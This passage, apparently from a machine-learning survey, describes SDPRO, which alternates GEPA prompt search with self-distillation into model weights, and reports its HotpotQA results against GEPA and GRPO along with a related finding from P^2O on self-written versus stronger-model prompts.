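SDPRO searches for better prompts with GEPA, in which a language model reads feedback from earlier runs and rewrites the prompt. It then uses self-distillation, with the improved prompt as privileged information, to move the prompt's benefit into the model's weights. SDPRO repeats this cycle, so each new search starts with a better model. It also works with systems that make several calls to a language model, such as one to search for documents and another to answer a question.

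On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, three cycles of SDPRO with Qwen3-8B beat GEPA by 4.7 points and GRPO by 22.5 points at equal compute. Scores did not fall on two other benchmarks, HoVer and IFBench. The lead over GEPA suggests that changing the weights improves on prompt search alone. But GEPA already uses written feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of critiques, and it doesn't show whether SDPRO would beat SDPO.

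*P^2O* (2026) also alternates between GEPA and training, and it compared prompts the policy wrote for itself with prompts written with Kimi-K2, a much stronger model. The Kimi-K2 prompts produced higher scores on hard validation problems, but after training, the model that had used its own prompts did better. According to *P^2O*, the stronger model's prompts bring out reasoning that is further from what the policy can do alone, so training transfers less of the benefit to the weights.
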